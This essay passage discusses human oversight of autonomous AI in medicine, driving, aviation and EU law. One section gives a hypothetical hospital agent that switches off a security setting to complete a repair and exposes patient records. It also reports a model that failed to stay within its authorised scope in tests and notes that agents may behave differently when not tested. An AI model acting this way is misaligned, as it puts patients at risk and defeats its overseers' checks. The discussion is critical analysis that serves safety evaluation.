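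That study tested radiologists working with the AI, so it can't establish how safe the AI is on its own. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the mammograms the AI clears contain a cancer that radiologists would have found, Vara would need about 30,000 cleared mammograms with no such cancer. It could check this on past mammograms, because radiologists have already read them.

Vara also monitors each clinic for changes in equipment, cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, the system can stop clearing mammograms at that clinic and send them all to radiologists. This is a good fallback, but some missed cancers take a year or more to appear, so monitoring will reveal a faulty scanner much sooner than a small rise in missed cancers.

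Utah is testing an AI from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the AI then handles later renewals in that class on its own. The plan covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Even if all 250 reviewed renewals in a class were right, the AI's true error rate in that class could be as high as 1.2 per cent.

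According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases during the first five months and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of its recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 per cent. In about 6.5 per cent of all cases, therefore, an AI working alone would have renewed a prescription when a doctor wanted more information first.

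Many of those renewals might have been harmless. But the agreement rate could also overstate the AI's performance, because the doctors judged each case from information the AI had gathered and could not easily notice what it had failed to ask. These results come from supervised mode, in which doctors still reviewed every recommendation.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the rules that would have prohibited Doctronic's AI prescription refill programme, and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor, but Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, wrote that the contract is unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. She also warned that companies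 may change an AI significantly after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

Other autonomous systems stay closer to the 2018 model. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a rival eye-screening system in over 1,200 patients. After the FDA cleared an AI product from UpDoc in June 2026, the law firm McGuireWoods wrote that it still expects most clinical AI to support clinicians rather than decide independently.

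### Staying within the authorised task

IDx-DR can't exceed its authority, because it has only three possible outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, and insufficient image quality. An AI agent that can run commands, send messages and use passwords can do much more than its task requires. Testers therefore have to check the actions the agent took as well as whether it completed the task.

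For example, a hospital asks an agent to repair its appointment system. The agent finds that a security setting is blocking the repair, switches it off and repairs the system. A test that checks only whether the appointment system works would count this as a success, even though the agent has exposed patients' records.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Making a model more capable does not fix this problem and may worsen it, because a more capable agent can find more ways around an obstacle.

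Rare lapses add up over a long task. If an agent takes 200 actions per task and exceeds its authority in 1 action in 10,000, it will do so in about 2 per cent of tasks. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a day would have about 20 tasks with a violation every day. To show that fewer than 1 task in 10,000 involves a violation, it would need about 30,000 tasks without one. Counting the 200 actions as separate cases would exaggerate the evidence, since one misunderstanding can affect many of them.

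Clean test results are also weaker evidence for an agent than for a device with three outputs. Giving an agent a new password or connecting it to another program lets it do things that no earlier test covered, and an agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently when it is not.

Enforcing the limits from outside the agent is safer. The hospital could give the agent a password that works only for the appointment system, so attempts to change the security settings fail. Testers can then attack that barrier directly instead of relying on the agent's restraint. But an agent with permission to email patients can still send them the wrong message, so the company also has to test how the agent uses the permissions it needs.

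### Must a person keep the final say?

Charles Billings, a physician and aviation researcher at NASA, gave the classic argument for human authority, which is that pilots must remain in command of the automation because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, reply that this principle is right in some situations but not in others. They argue that a machine sometimes has to take authority without the person's approval, because the person may be too slow or may have misunderstood the situation.

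One of their examples is a driver who does not brake when the car in front slows sharply. The probability that a warning prevents the crash is

P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer notices that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds in time)

Automatic braking removes the last of the three probabilities from the calculation. If they are 95, 99 and 70 per cent, a warning prevents 66 per cent of these crashes and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent.

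This comparison covers only situations that are actually dangerous. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that needless braking does more harm than a needless warning. Their result therefore justifies giving the machine authority only if false alarms are rare enough. The takeoff model's comparison of the pilot and the computer also depends on how often false alarms occur.

Their other example is a driver about to move into a lane where a faster car is approaching. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel, or ignore the driver's steering. Ignoring the driver prevents the most crashes when the computer is right. But if the computer mistakes an empty lane for an occupied one, the driver can't swerve into it to avoid a child in the road. With the stiffer wheel, the driver can still swerve by turning the wheel harder.

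In driving simulator experiments, people readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a car that ignored their steering, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that prevents them from doing what they want. Letting the driver overpower the machine is a sensible compromise when there is time and the driver may have information the machine lacks.

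### Authority without responsibility

Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command remains responsible for the flight even when a machine takes over authority. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State, said in a 2026 talk covered by Aerospace America that pilots can delegate authority to automation and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. This applies even to remote pilots.

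Pritchett objects to designs that leave a pilot responsible for automation that does not show what it is doing or signal that it needs help when it reaches its limits. She also warns against judging pilots by accidents alone. Roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights have a technical malfunction, which pilots usually handle without incident. A fair test of a system that replaces pilots would have to include those malfunctions.

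Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators received much of the early blame. Other instruments could have revealed the leak, but the operators had to interpret them while more than 100 alarms were sounding.

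Responsibility is harder to assign in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The driver deserved some blame, since an attentive person would probably have seen Herzberg. But investigators also faulted Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation.

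In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that a supervisor is morally responsible only if they have enough power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation and enough self-control to act. To be effective, a supervisor must also want to reduce the risk. By this standard, an operator is not responsible for an error that was hidden from them, even if they signed the form, but the people who chose the arrangement may be.

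### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and in running critical infrastructure. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

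- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system that acts alone could comply if someone can monitor and stop it. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

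The law names automation bias, but awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alert knew that they should check other indicators. Sterz and colleagues think the provision looks out of place, because supervisors are also prone to many other biases, fatigue and boredom. They also criticise the article for not making clear what counts as effective. The article sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, so a company could train its staff about automation bias without measuring whether they catch errors.

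These rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight and argued in 2022 that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. People often can't provide the oversight the policies require, but requiring it makes a system look safe enough to use. Green wants organisations to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight.

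Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI to detect fraud, and the AI wrongly accuses 100 people. Caseworkers review every accusation, but if they catch only 5 per cent of the errors, 95 innocent people still lose their benefits. When critics object, the agency can point to the review. Without the caseworkers, the agency might have had to fix the AI or stop using it.

Green's argument is convincing wherever nobody has measured how often operators catch errors. But operators do catch them in some settings, as Sterz and colleagues note, so oversight isn't always useless. Nor does the argument show that the AI should act alone. If neither the AI nor its supervisors are good enough, the agency should go back to having people investigate fraud themselves.

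Defenders of human decision-making argue that some choices need an accountable person, regardless of error rates. When a court sends someone to prison or an authority takes a child from its parents, they say, those affected should be able to ask a person for the reasons and challenge them. European data protection law reflects this concern by restricting fully automated decisions that have serious effects.

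The reply is persuasive when a decision concerns what someone deserves, because no set of test cases can settle that. It is much less persuasive when the question is whether a heart needs an electric shock. Having an accountable person decide does not help a dying patient if that person is slower and less accurate than the machine, and someone can still answer for approving the device.

Even for a prison sentence, the reply supports keeping a person in charge only if that person really makes the decision. If a judge spends 30 seconds confirming an AI's recommendation, the defendant has someone to blame, but the judge has not properly considered the case.
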